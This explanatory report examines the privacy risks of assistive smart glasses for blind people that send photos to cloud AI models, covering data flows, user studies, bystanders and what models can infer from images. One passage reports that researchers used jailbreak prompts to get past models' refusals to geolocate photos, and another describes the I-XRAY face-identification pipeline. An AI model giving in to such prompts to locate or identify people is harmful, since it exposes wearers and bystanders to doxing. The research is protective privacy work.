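# Sending Images and Questions from Assistive Wearables to Cloud AI Models: Privacy and Security Risks, and What Reduces Them

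## What leaves the device when a wearer asks about a scene?

An assistive wearable is a device that a disabled person wears to get information about their surroundings. Most current ones are glasses with a camera, a microphone and small speakers in the frame. A blind or low-vision person asks a question aloud, such as what is on a menu, and hears an answer a few seconds later. To get the answer, the glasses usually send the question and a photograph of whatever is in front of the wearer to an AI model on a company's servers. Nearly every privacy and security problem with these devices starts with that photograph and question.

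Many people might use such a device. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 studies on navigation aids, cites estimates of about 43 million blind people worldwide and 295 million with moderate-to-severe visual impairment. White canes and guide dogs, the traditional aids, help with walking, but neither can read a sign or identify the entrance to a building. Reading is often what people ask about first. It was the pressing question for Charlie Haley, 87, when he learned to use AI glasses, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh veterans with visual impairments offered a measure of independence* (2026). Donald Overton, an Army veteran who lost his sight in Iraq, uses Meta's glasses to get through airports and read dinner menus, according to Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs*, which takes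 the story from Meta's publicity.

Assistive wearables are mostly ordinary consumer goods. *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit* (Lindblom, 2026) reports that two organizations for blind people gave 20 pairs of the standard glasses to veterans with vision loss that September. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026, 81.3% of them Meta's, according to *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026). Blind wearers get the same hardware and privacy policy as sighted buyers.

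A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, answers the wearer's question. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an answer. Cloud offloading means sending the input to a remote server for inference instead of running the model nearby. The model host is the company whose servers run the model, and it is often not the company that made the glasses or the app.

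### The services, and whose servers run the model

Five services matter most here, and for some of them it is surprisingly hard to find out where the pictures go.

Meta's glasses are the simplest case. Meta runs both the assistant, Meta AI, and the phone app, and the pictures go to Meta's servers. Techwalla, relying on the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that scene description and voice commands are always processed there. Captions and translation are a partial exception, because the glasses or the phone app may process them under the privacy policy in force since 29 June 2026 (Meta, 2026). Meta also reserves the right to pass a wearer's prompt or photo to third parties, which it lists on a separate page.

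Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by live video. It has more than 900,000 blind and low-vision users, according to Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses* (2026), a question-and-answer sheet for shop staff. The app's AI feature, Be My AI, describes photos. Be My Eyes' undated help page, *Be My AI*, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT, but the company's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since September, mentions only an "AI provider" in the United States. Be My AI therefore probably uses OpenAI's models, but they may not run on OpenAI's servers, since Microsoft also sells access to them from its own data centers.

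Aira charges by the minute for human interpreters who look through the user's camera, and it offers a free photo chat called Access AI. Aira's *Our Privacy Policy* (2024) lists generative AI suppliers among the recipients of personal data but does not name them. Soon afterwards, in a notice to users titled *In Case You Missed It*, Aira promised not to share Access AI sessions with third parties. The two statements are consistent only if hired suppliers do not count as third parties, and few users would guess that. Aira also works with Google DeepMind on a visual interpreter for blind people, a research prototype described in Google DeepMind's *Project Astra*. Under Aira's *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service*, people who choose to join the test let Aira share their session recordings with its AI partner for training.

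Envision, a Dutch company, launched what it describes as the first AI glasses for blind people in 2020. It now makes Ally, an assistant for any general-purpose smart glasses, and its earlier app reached nearly a million people, as a founder wrote in Envision's *All we had, as far as we could* (2026). Envision's *ally Is Here* (2025) announced Ally in March 2025. The privacy policy on the company's main website (Envision, 2021) was last amended in July 2021, before that announcement, and does not name a model host. Envision may close before it updates the policy. Combs (2026), in *Envision to end operations and stop product development*, reported in October that the company would close unless it found a partner.

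Seeing AI, Microsoft's free phone app, can read short printed text on the phone without a connection. Its fuller descriptions come from cloud models that Microsoft also runs.

### One question at a kitchen table

A wearer at a kitchen table holds up a pill bottle and asks the glasses to read the label. The wearer wants perhaps a dozen words of print, but the photo also shows an envelope with the wearer's name and address, a relative across the table, and a window onto the street. This happens because the camera points wherever the wearer's head points, and nobody crops the photo before the glasses send it.

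The wearer starts a request with a wake phrase ("Hey Meta" on Meta's glasses) or a button press. The microphone then records the question and any other audible sound, such as a relative talking nearby. The voice interactions that Meta processes include background sound and recordings that start by mistake.

Next the camera takes a photo, and the glasses send it over a short-range wireless link to an app on the wearer's phone. The app combines the photo with the question, as audio or a transcript, and an account identifier, then sends them over the internet to the app maker's server. That server checks the account and may add instructions for the model, such as to put the most useful information first for someone who cannot see the picture. If another company hosts the model, the server forwards the whole request to that company. With Meta's own assistant, the app maker and the model host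 are usually the same company, so one company holds the account, the picture and the answer.

At the model host, the VLM converts the photo and question into numbers and generates a reply a fragment of a word at a time. The reply returns by the same route, software converts it to speech, and the wearer hears the label through the glasses. Copies of the photo may now exist on the phone, at the app maker and at the model host, and how long each copy lasts depends on that company's storage terms.

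Sunglass Hut tells its staff that when a wearer takes a photo only to keep it, the photo stays on their device unless they share it with Meta or someone else. A blind wearer gets a description of a photo by sharing it with Meta AI, which makes the photo subject to Meta's terms. Local storage therefore does little for the privacy of someone who bought the glasses to ask questions.

Suppose the wearer then asks how many tablets to take. A VLM keeps nothing between requests, so the software must supply the earlier photo, question and answer again, either from the phone or from a copy stored on a server. Be My Eyes lets users ask follow-up questions and add pictures from other angles, and each addition makes the model's input larger. By the third question, that input includes a short conversation about someone's medication.

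The request is ordinary, but it goes against much of what Be My Eyes asks of its users. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), they agree not to rely on Be My AI for medical matters such as reading a prescription dosage. In its privacy policy, the company advises them not to share mail that shows their address or information about their medicines. Anyone who intentionally submits another person's face also warrants that the person has consented, though it is unclear whether a relative in the background counts as intentional. The larger problem is that users can't follow this advice without knowing what is in the frame, which is often what they wanted to find out.

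### What travels with the picture

Along with the photo, Meta collects the date and time, technical details of the camera, the length of the voice interaction and the hardware version of the glasses. It also collects location if the wearer has turned on location services for the app. Even with location services off, Meta's assistant may work out a general location from the picture to answer the question.

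Other data describes the person. Be My Eyes holds a name, an email address, a country and time zone, device identifiers, and the connection's IP address, which it or its suppliers may use to estimate a rough location. It also records whether somebody registered as a blind or low-vision user or as a sighted volunteer. The account therefore contains health information before the user takes any photo, although Be My Eyes states that it does not use that information when it processes photos. Envision states in the App Store listing for *Ally* that it may link location, contact information and identifiers to the user. Aira lists the same three for its own app, along with usage data and diagnostics.

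A third stream of data leaves the device whether or not the wearer asks anything. Meta (2025) states that its AI glasses generate data about their performance, use and surroundings "continuously and in real-time", and that this data is stored on the glasses, the phone and Meta's servers. Meta automatically uses some of this data, including battery and Wi-Fi status, the temperature of the glasses, and when and how often the person uses them.

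Not all of this has to reach the model host. An app maker can remove the account details and forward only the picture and the question, so that the host sees the app company as its customer, not the wearer. Be My Eyes says it prefers a similar approach, giving suppliers personal information only when they need it. But the company acknowledges that photos go to its AI provider with whatever personal information they contain. In the kitchen example, the host still receives the name and address that the app maker removed, because they are on the envelope in the photo.

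One request usually amounts to between a few hundred kilobytes and a few megabytes, almost all of it the picture. A 12-megapixel photo, a common size for current camera glasses, takes about 3 megabytes at two bits per pixel, a typical rate for a compressed photograph. If the app first shrinks it to one megapixel, it takes about 250 kilobytes. Five seconds of compressed speech add around 15 kilobytes, and the same question as text adds a few dozen bytes. On a connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, shrinking the photo cuts its upload time from 2.4 seconds to 0.2. Shrinking does less for privacy, because a picture sharp enough for the model to read the small print on a pill bottle is usually sharp enough for it to read an envelope lying next to the bottle.

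Live sessions send far more data. Sunglass Hut describes a mode on Meta's glasses that listens continuously, with the camera's indicator light on, until the wearer pauses or ends it. If such a session sent one small picture per second, it would upload 15 megabytes a minute.

### Why the glasses do not answer by themselves

If the model ran inside the frame, none of this data would have to leave the device, but memory and power make that difficult. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, is small by current standards. Stored at four bits per parameter, it still fills 3.5 gigabytes of working memory, and the chip has to read nearly all of that for each word fragment it produces. Producing ten fragments a second means reading about 35 gigabytes a second, which can easily draw several watts.

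Battery capacity limits the AI models that glasses can run themselves. The Ally Solos glasses weigh 42 grams and run for 10 hours on a charge, according to Double Tap's *Envision Unveils Pre-Order For New Ally Solos Glasses*. If the battery stores one watt-hour, which is plausible for a frame that light, the glasses draw an average of a tenth of a watt over those 10 hours. A chip drawing a steady five watts would empty the battery in 12 minutes, so a running conversation would not be feasible. Short answers are more practical, since ten seconds at five watts uses about 1.4% of the charge, but the chip would still need enough memory for the model and would give off heat a few millimeters from the wearer's temple. Model hosts run much larger models on server chips that draw hundreds of watts each.

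Designers therefore move the work off the wearable. The Ally Solos glasses leave processing to the phone to save battery life and keep the price down, according to Double Tap's *Envision Launches Ally Solos*, and offline text reading is among the features planned for later. Zandi and colleagues describe recent navigation research as moving from the cloud onto wearable and mobile devices, but most of the models they review detect obstacles, a task that needs a far smaller model than answering any question about any scene.

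### Who might see it

When the wearer at the kitchen table chooses a product, they accept a device maker, an app maker and a model host, knowingly or not, along with the other parties that come with those three. The relative across the table has chosen none of them. The policies of Be My Eyes, Aira and Envision also let user data pass to a future owner if the company is sold. Envision is looking for a partner, so that clause could soon matter.

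| Party | How the picture or the question could reach them |
|---|---|
| Device maker | Its software runs the glasses and often the phone app. Meta states that Luxottica, which manufactures the frames, gets no photos or videos from their use. |
| App maker | Its server receives the request and forwards it. |
| Model host | Its computers must process the picture to answer. |
| Contractors and employees | Some companies have people review users' data to improve products. With Aira, users can also choose to send a chat to a human interpreter for checking. |
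| Courts and police | They can demand data that a company holds. Meta, Be My Eyes and Aira all provide for legal disclosure. |
| A future owner | It may acquire stored user data along with the business. |
| Thieves | They could steal the phone, take over the account or break into a company's servers. |
| Anyone on the network | The owner of the Wi-Fi or the internet provider carries the traffic. Encryption hides the content from them, but they can still observe its size, its timing and the server it goes to. |

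## How often do the images hold private things, and can the wearer tell?

How much the companies and people in that table could learn depends on what the photos contain. Private visual content is anything in an image that a person would not want strangers to see, such as a bank card, a prescription or a face. The best-known count of such content in blind people's photos comes from a phone app that predates today's AI assistants.

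VizWiz, released in 2011, let a blind person photograph something, ask a question about it and get an answer from a remote human helper. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019), in *VizWiz-Priv*, looked for private content in 13,626 of its pictures and found some in 5,537. They treated another 31,173 pictures as clean because those had passed an earlier privacy screening, so about 12% of all 44,799 pictures were counted as private. Deciding what is private takes judgment, and two experts who independently checked the same 250 pictures agreed on 90% of them.

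The researchers sorted what they found into 23 categories. Some were objects, such as faces, tattoos and pregnancy tests, and the rest were mostly things that carry private text, such as letters, computer screens, pill bottles and credit cards. Text made up 58% of the 8,862 private regions they outlined, and faces made up about three quarters of the remainder. A few categories are mild. Street signs counted, presumably because they reveal a location, but blind people in a later study rated them as almost no concern. However, many people keep private things away from such apps, so Gurari and colleagues think the real need for help with private material is larger than their data shows.

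The 12% also combines two very different rates, which matters for glasses because their pictures nearly always come with a question. Of the 33,858 VizWiz pictures that had a question attached, 1,403 (about 4%) held private content, compared with 38% of the 10,941 without one. The reason for the gap is unclear. Someone who asks ten questions a day would send about three private pictures a week at the 4% rate, and eight or nine at the 12% rate.

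Users often wanted help with the private thing itself. In 62% of the 1,403 private pictures with a question, removing the private part would have made the question unanswerable. That was true of 58 of the 59 pictures of pregnancy tests, 114 of 137 with pill bottles or boxes, and 15 of 20 with credit cards. In about 81% of the pictures that showed a face, however, the answer did not depend on it. A service that refused every private picture would therefore fail people when they needed to read something, while one that accepted every picture would collect many faces it didn't need.

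### Why glasses may differ from phones

Gurari and colleagues left pictures from wearable cameras to future work, so their percentages do not apply directly to wearables. A VizWiz user typically held a phone up to one object, and two thirds of the private pictures contained a single private region. Glasses usually capture a wider scene from farther away, like the kitchen table photo that included an envelope and a relative.

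Accidental exposure, especially of faces, is probably more common with glasses than with phones. Wearers already have their glasses on in a clinic or a bedroom, where they might have hesitated to take out a phone. Live sessions also give private things many more chances to appear. Distance can reduce exposure, since a letter across the room may be too small to read. It seems fairly safe to me to infer that glasses expose more by accident, but how much more is a guess.

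### Checking a frame one cannot see

A blind person can tidy the table, get dressed and feel for loose papers before taking a photo, but can't look at it afterwards and crop out anything private, as a sighted person can. Software that flags nudity, documents or bystanders could help, and it already exists for sighted people. According to *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (Das, Firuj and colleagues, 2026), nobody has adapted it for blind people, so they still lack a way to find out whether a photo contains something sensitive before they share it.

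Some people now ask an AI model to check their photos for private details. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 blind and low-vision Americans between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*. One had Be My AI confirm that an apartment number was not visible in a photo meant for a friend's birthday post. Another, who keeps pictures of her child off social media, asked whether there was a child in the shot.

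This kind of check works well when the concern is followers on social media. It doesn't keep private content from the model host, which has to receive the photo to check it. If the photo shows a bank statement, the host already has it by the time the warning arrives. Glasses usually don't pause for a check anyway. Checking on the phone itself would avoid sending the photo to the host first, but Seeing AI's offline text reader would not detect a person in a doorway.

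The check can also be wrong. One of Sharma's interviewees photographed a pregnancy test and was told several times that it was positive, but after more photos the answer changed to negative. The obvious way for a blind user to deal with an unreliable answer is to take another picture, which sends another image of the private object to the cloud.

### What users mind, and from whom

In spring 2020, Stangl, Shiroma and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Concerns for Visual Assistance Technologies*, interviewed 18 totally blind people in the United States and Canada. Each rated how concerned they were about 21 types of private content, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (extremely concerned, enough to change behavior at once). They rated each type five times, once as public information and four times as something shared, knowingly or unknowingly, with a human or an AI helper. The table gives the average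 ratings for some of the types.

| Content | Public | Human, knowingly | Human, unknowingly | AI, knowingly | AI, unknowingly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial account information | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Naked body | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Pregnancy test result | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Pill bottle with name and address | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Letter with name and address | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
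| Face | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

For bank details, whether the person knew about the sharing mattered most. Not knowing raised the rating by 0.6 with either kind of helper, while replacing the human with an AI lowered it by only 0.3. For nakedness, the kind of helper mattered more than knowing, and the AI was noticeably less troubling. That makes sense if people fear misuse of their bank details but embarrassment about nakedness, since an AI can copy an account number but cannot be shocked by a naked body. Only 18 people answered the questions, which were hypothetical and always in the same order, so differences of a few tenths are suggestive at best.

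The most common reason participants gave for worrying was that they did not know what companies did with their pictures. They gave this reason 55 times about unknowingly sharing private things with an AI and 13 times about doing so with a human. Several had assumed that no person would ever see an image sent to an AI. One asked, "What happens to the picture after it runs through the database?"

People's comfort with sharing photos also depends on who the human helper is. Akter, Dosono and colleagues (2020), in *I am uncomfortable sharing what I can't see*, surveyed 155 visually impaired people online. Each respondent imagined sending photos to one kind of helper (family, friends or volunteers). The photos showed a dress at home, medicines at the office or a soda can in a restaurant, and respondents rated their comfort with ten other things that might be in the background, such as a credit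 card or a messy room. They worried most about revealing information that could identify them, particularly to volunteers, because they feared identity theft. They were more comfortable with family seeing embarrassing things than with friends seeing them. Even with family, however, some people were reluctant to ask for help because they disliked bothering their relatives.

This work predates AI models that can hold a conversation about a picture, and Akter's survey did not ask about AI helpers. In Sharma's interviews, held after such models arrived, people described using AI for private tasks instead of asking another person. The person with the pregnancy test did not want to rely on anyone else for something so personal. Another used Be My AI and ChatGPT to understand a mammogram report. Before, she would have called her sister, who would have asked her own husband, or she would have booked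 another appointment. A third, who had tax documents to read at night, preferred an AI to waking her family or showing the documents to a volunteer. She said she trusted AI more than volunteers but not more than her family.

Other interviewees set different limits. One kept medical records away from AI tools and took them to relatives or to Aira's interpreters, who are bound by confidentiality agreements. Another preferred a vetted volunteer's help with credit cards. A third would not let an AI process a photo from an expensive restaurant because he feared he could lose his disability benefits if there were evidence of a nice dinner.

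The interviewees who liked AI for intimate matters still cared where the pictures went. Across the group, people asked for on-device processing, zero retention (a guarantee that the company keeps no copy after answering) and redaction (covering private details in an image before it is sent). One had scanned a bank statement while wondering whether the AI was saving the account number. Another owned glasses from both Envision and Meta and did not know whether they processed camera and location data locally.

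I don't think these attitudes conflict. With an AI, a user can check a pregnancy test without showing it to her mother, whose reaction matters to her, but the image goes to a company that has no personal interest in the result and may store it. Users want privacy from people they know without the risk that a company keeps their images. We don't know how common this view is among blind people, because Sharma and colleagues recruited only people who already used generative AI, and few of them could afford smart glasses.

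Das and colleagues have since tested part of the redaction idea with 20 blind and visually impaired people. The researchers described images containing sensitive material to the participants, who said they would be more comfortable sharing filtered versions than unfiltered ones with family, friends and strangers. Preferences varied by content, and pixelation was the least popular filter. The images were not the participants' own, so the study measured how comfortable people expected to feel.

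*Dump it, Destroy it, Send it to Data Heaven* (Stangl, Sadjo and colleagues, 2023) reports stricter expectations from an earlier group, 16 totally blind people interviewed in autumn 2021 who used visual assistance services at least weekly. Twelve of them called visual privacy very or absolutely essential in daily life. The participants expected companies never to collect images with private content, to show them in real time who was handling their data and why, and to involve blind people in building any privacy software. Taken literally, the first expectation would stop a remote service from reading a prescription, and tasks like that are a main reason to use such a service. The expectation is reasonable if "collect" means "keep", or if the reading happens on the wearer's phone.

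### How free is the choice?

Companies generally assume that a wearer who accepts the terms and sends a photo has consented to what is then done with it. Stangl and colleagues (2022) doubt that this consent is always valid. They cite European data protection law, which requires that a person be able to refuse consent without being put at a disadvantage. A blind person who refuses may not get the photo described. The law also requires that the person be informed, and a blind user who cannot check what the photo shows may not be.

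The companies also gave users little information. Stangl and colleagues collected the privacy policies of 13 companies in autumn 2019 and checked them again in May 2021. Nine disclosed that they collected images. None gave a retention period for images, though eight of the 13 gave one for personal data in general. None offered a way to opt out of image collection, and only Adobe told users that they could delete their images. Six of the 13 were large firms such as Apple and Google, whose general policies cover many products, so some of these gaps may reflect broad drafting more than concealment. Some disclosures have improved since then, such as Be My Eyes' current policy on photos.

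One could reply that blind people do have alternatives. They can ask a relative, call a volunteer, pay an interpreter or use an offline text reader, and many of Sharma's interviewees switched to AI after years of doing these things. On this view, they have weighed the drawbacks and made a choice, and treating their consent as worthless would be patronizing. Taking AI away to protect privacy would leave them worse off.

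I find this reply persuasive for a soup can, but less so for a pill bottle at two in the morning, when the relative is asleep, the volunteer is a stranger and the offline reader may not be able to read a curved label. Gurari and colleagues likewise argue that showing a prescription bottle may be a lesser evil than taking the wrong pills. How free the wearer's choice is depends on the task and the hour, but they accept the terms once, when setting up the glasses, and that acceptance covers every case.

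Reading the label requires a computer to process the picture, but it does not require the company to keep the picture for months or train a model on it. A person who has no other way to read the label can reasonably accept the processing, but we can't infer from their need whether they also want the storage or training. The objection to consent is therefore weak against sending photos at all, and much stronger against terms that make storage or training a condition of getting an answer.

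### Bystanders, sighted and blind

Bystanders, meaning anyone else who appears in the wearer's images or sound, usually have no say and, unlike the wearer, get nothing in return. Blind respondents to Akter and colleagues' survey worried more about bystanders' privacy than their own when a photo captured people. One had no problem with showing their own face but would not photograph people at other restaurant tables. Other people's belongings raise the same problem. One of Sharma's interviewees did not know how to handle a roommate's things appearing in pictures.

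In *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders*, Akter, Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 128 visually impaired people as potential wearers and 136 sighted people as bystanders. Both groups feared that the device's AI would misdescribe people, for example by mistaking their identity or guessing their gender. A blind wearer is unlikely to catch such a mistake, and the bystander never hears it.

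Blind people are bystanders too, and they have a harder time avoiding other people's cameras. Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *If sighted people know, I should be able to know*, compared 90 visually impaired people, 50 of them completely blind, with 96 sighted people across 12 situations involving phones, smart glasses and security cameras. In every situation, 70% to 90% of the blind respondents said they could seldom or never tell that a camera was capturing them. Most sighted respondents said they could tell at least sometimes, except when the camera was in glasses.

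Visually impaired respondents were least comfortable with a stranger wearing smart glasses in a public bathroom, which made 65 of the 90 uncomfortable. Across the smart glasses situations, though, they were more comfortable than sighted people. In follow-up interviews with 16 of them, several sympathized with disabled people who need cameras, and seven expressed some form of resignation about privacy, which may partly explain the difference. So a higher comfort rating does not necessarily mean someone has agreed to be filmed. The sighted respondents also came from a paid online panel more than a year later, which makes small differences between the groups hard to trust.

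The usual safeguard for bystanders is the camera's indicator light, which people with low vision may sometimes notice but blind people cannot see. Interviewees said they relied on shutter sounds, which the camera's owner can often mute, or on somebody telling them. Asking the owner to stop did not fully help because, as one put it, "there's no way for me to verify that." This problem is likely to come up most often when the wearers are blind too. When organizations give glasses to a group of blind veterans, as they did in Detroit, the people most often in front of those cameras may be other blind people.

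## What can be worked out from an image beyond the answer?

A photo can reveal information that it doesn't directly show. In the kitchen photo, anyone who can read the envelope learns the wearer's address. Even without the envelope, a model may be able to work out the neighborhood from the buildings visible through the window. Face-search software may be able to identify the relative, and the drug named on the pill bottle suggests an illness.

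### Finding a place without GPS

Cameras can store GPS coordinates in a photo file, and an app can delete them before sending the photo. A VLM can often work out the location anyway, because it learned from enormous numbers of pictures and texts how places differ. A yellow line down the middle of a road is standard in the United States but unusual in most of Europe. Plants indicate the climate. License plates, roof shapes, the language on a shop sign and the design of trash bins narrow down the location further.

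*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) traces the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it located street scenes from large cities. The model first listed what it could see, then compared those details with what it had learned. In one scene, it narrowed the location to Indonesia or Malaysia from the words "khusus inap" and "keluar" on signs. It then chose one station in Jakarta as its candidate, based on the name "Gambir", a railway company's logo and a distant monument. Finally, it checked that candidate against online maps and street photographs.

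The model mentioned building style in its reasoning for 97% of the scenes, but its average error was smallest when it used a station, bus stop or airport, and next smallest when it used written text. Its guesses tended to be either very close or badly wrong. Zhang and Cheng think the model depends on finding one or two decisive details, and otherwise guesses roughly from the general look of the place.

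A small detail can reveal where a photo was taken. In *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small floor sign in Khmer script that places a scene in Cambodia. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that across 525 outdoor photos, climate, terrain and vegetation mostly revealed the region, while small local details revealed the spot. Sighted people often overlook such details, and a blind wearer can't look for them. Software can alter them before a photo leaves the device, but only if the wearer has the software and it finds the right details.

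Text probably makes it easier to tell where blind wearers' photos were taken than where most photos were, since reading is one of the main things they use the glasses for. A menu usually has the restaurant's name, and a receipt often has the store's address.

### How close the guesses come

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, built DoxBench, a set of 500 iPhone photos from six areas of California. Many imitate pictures that people post online, such as selfies outside a home. They asked each model where the photos were taken, and gave the same task to 268 people who could search the internet but had little practice. California law treats a location as precise if it places someone within 1,850 feet (about 564 meters). GPT-5 came that close for 17.4% of the photos and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.7%, compared with 6.0% for the people. The median error was 4.4 kilometers for GPT-5,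 4.6 kilometers for Gemini and 37 kilometers for the people. These medians exclude photos for which the model gave no usable address, which were about a fifth of the photos for GPT-5.

The models did not use web search in that test. On 50 street pictures from across the United States, OpenAI's o3 guessed the location to within 564 meters for 16% of the pictures without web search and 34% with it.

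In September 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the DoxBench test in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, using photos that show a person around a home. GPT-5 placed 19.1% of them within 1 kilometer, with a median error of 5.8 kilometers. For the 150 photos the researchers considered most at risk, the figures were 20.0% and 5.3 kilometers. They left out photos of people in public places because, they wrote, models are very poor at locating them. But Luo and colleagues had found those photos the easiest to locate, so GPT-5 might do better on the full set.

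GPT-5 refuses many questions about a photo's location, so Wang and colleagues used jailbreak prompts, which are instructions written to get around a model's refusals. Their figures therefore show what GPT-5 can do with such prompts. Without them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 29% of direct requests for coordinates. In one trial, the best jailbreak prompts got an address from both models every time. Over 94% of the refusals still described clues to the location. Refusals also restrict only people who use the public product. The company that runs the model could probably ask the same questions without being refused.

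How accurately a model can locate a photo depends heavily on the kind of photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 older models. The best, GPT-4.1, came within 1 kilometer for 61% of pictures that resembled social media posts, about 85% of which contained text. On street views from around the world, it came within 100 kilometers for only 11.6%. The table shows how often other models placed unaltered photos within 1 kilometer (roughly a neighborhood) and 25 kilometers (roughly a city) of the right spot.

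| Photos | Tested by | Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California homes with a person visible | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 19.1% | 59.3% |
| Street views from 88 countries | Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 5.1% | 20.2% |
| Outdoor photos worldwide, no famous landmarks | Shi and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% |
| Outdoor photos worldwide, no famous landmarks | Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% |
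| Photos worldwide, no dominant famous landmark | Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1% | 55.2% |
| City panoramas showing all four directions | Zhang and Cheng | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 81.7% |

The panoramas contain much more evidence than one photo does. A live session, in which the wearer turns from side to side while the camera runs, may be closer to a panorama than to a single photo. Luo and colleagues excluded private interiors, and Shi and colleagues used only outdoor photos, so the figures don't apply to a photo of a kitchen, which is probably much harder to locate if it shows no window or readable text.

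Attackers in most of these tests also had only the picture to work from. The company that receives a wearer's request can often estimate the city from the internet connection, so it needs the picture only to locate the wearer within that city.

Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini-3.1-Pro named the right city for 51.3% of photos not dominated by a famous landmark, and GPT-5.4 for 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 48.3%, so the newer Google model was only slightly better. None of these tests used the most capable models on sale in late 2026, so the table probably understates what those models can do.

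### Recognizing the photographer instead of the place

Many specialized location tools compare a photo with a large collection of photos whose locations are known, either by learning from the collection or by searching it. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a flaw in how researchers test these tools. In four of the five benchmarks checked, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from people whose other photos were in the collection. One person's photos tend to share a camera, shooting habits and a home region, so a tool could score well by recognizing the photographer.

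The researchers measured the effect by removing the test photographers' other pictures from the collections. On a street-view benchmark, this cut the share of photos for which PLONK, the top-ranked tool, named the right country from 73.6% to 46.9%. Removing the same number of pictures at random made almost no difference. General-purpose VLMs don't use the collections, so their scores stayed the same and their ranks rose. Gemini-3.8-Flash went from fourth to first with 66.4%, and GPT-6.1-Sol from sixth to second with 57.9%. On a set of Flickr photos, Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.3% within 1 kilometer of the true location, and GPT-6.1-Sol placed 17.2%.

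Earlier rankings therefore made specialized tools look more dangerous than ordinary AI models, but the ordinary models do better on a photo by an unknown person. This is worse for privacy because anyone can use an ordinary model.

The flawed benchmark may still be a realistic test for wearers, because a company that stores someone's earlier photos with their locations has the same advantage as a tool whose database includes the test photographer's other pictures. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest how much that could help. The best specialized tool beat Gemini-3.8-Flash by 6 percentage points at locating photos to within 1 kilometer when a Flickr photographer's other pictures were in the database, but lost by 9 when they were absent. The researchers did not test glasses, and individual wearers may be harder to tell apart because thousands of them own the same camera model.

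### Putting a name to a face

Face-search software converts a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among faces it has already converted. If the matching picture comes from a web page that also gives a name, the search has identified the person.

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used camera glasses to identify people and find their personal details, in a project they called I-XRAY. The glasses, Meta's Ray-Bans, served only as a camera that few people would notice. The students streamed video from them to Instagram, and a computer detected faces in the stream. PimEyes, a public face-search site, then found web pages showing the same person, and a language model extracted a name from those pages. People-search sites supplied details such as a home address, which went to an app on the students' phones. The students did not release their software,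 but the services it relied on were already available to the public.

Mehrotra and Cameron reported for WIRED on 4 June 2026 that Meta had added face-recognition code to the phone app for its glasses (*Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta’s smart glasses contain code*). The feature, called NameTag internally, would identify people in the camera's view and alert the wearer when it recognized someone. It was apparently not switched on. Core components had been in the app since as early as January, according to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026).

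Meta replied that it was exploring such features, but that nothing had reached consumers and it had made no final decision. It added, "we are not building a central face database." One day after the report, the company removed the code from the app, which WIRED said was on more than 50 million phones. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had also said the software "does not exist". That is hard to reconcile with the code WIRED found, unless Meta meant a finished product.

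Face recognition doesn't need a central database. Glasses could compare faces only with people the wearer has saved, such as family and colleagues, using a list stored on the phone. This would be far less intrusive than I-XRAY, which could identify strangers. It would also be very useful to blind people, who otherwise have to wait for someone to speak to know who has come into the room. But the software would have to examine every face in view, including those of people who never agreed to it, and legal limits on face data may still apply.

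### Age, income, illness and the person behind the camera

Objects in a room can reveal personal details about the people who live there. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on pictures where the clues came from objects and surroundings instead of people. The models inferred attributes of the pictures' owners, such as age and income, with up to 77.6% accuracy. More capable models did better, so current models would probably exceed that figure.

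Once a model has worked out which neighborhood a kitchen is in, it can start with the average income there and adjust its estimate based on the appliances and grocery brands. Such estimates can matter a great deal to disabled people. The interviewee who kept a restaurant photo away from AI feared that this kind of conclusion could threaten his disability benefits, though one expensive dinner is weak evidence of someone's income.

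Blind wearers reveal more about their health than most people because they have to photograph medicines to read them. Latanoprost eye drops nearly always mean glaucoma or raised eye pressure. Metformin usually means type 2 diabetes, although doctors also prescribe it for polycystic ovary syndrome. The medicine might also belong to a relative. A wrong guess can still do harm if an insurer or employer acts on it, and the wearer may never find out about it.

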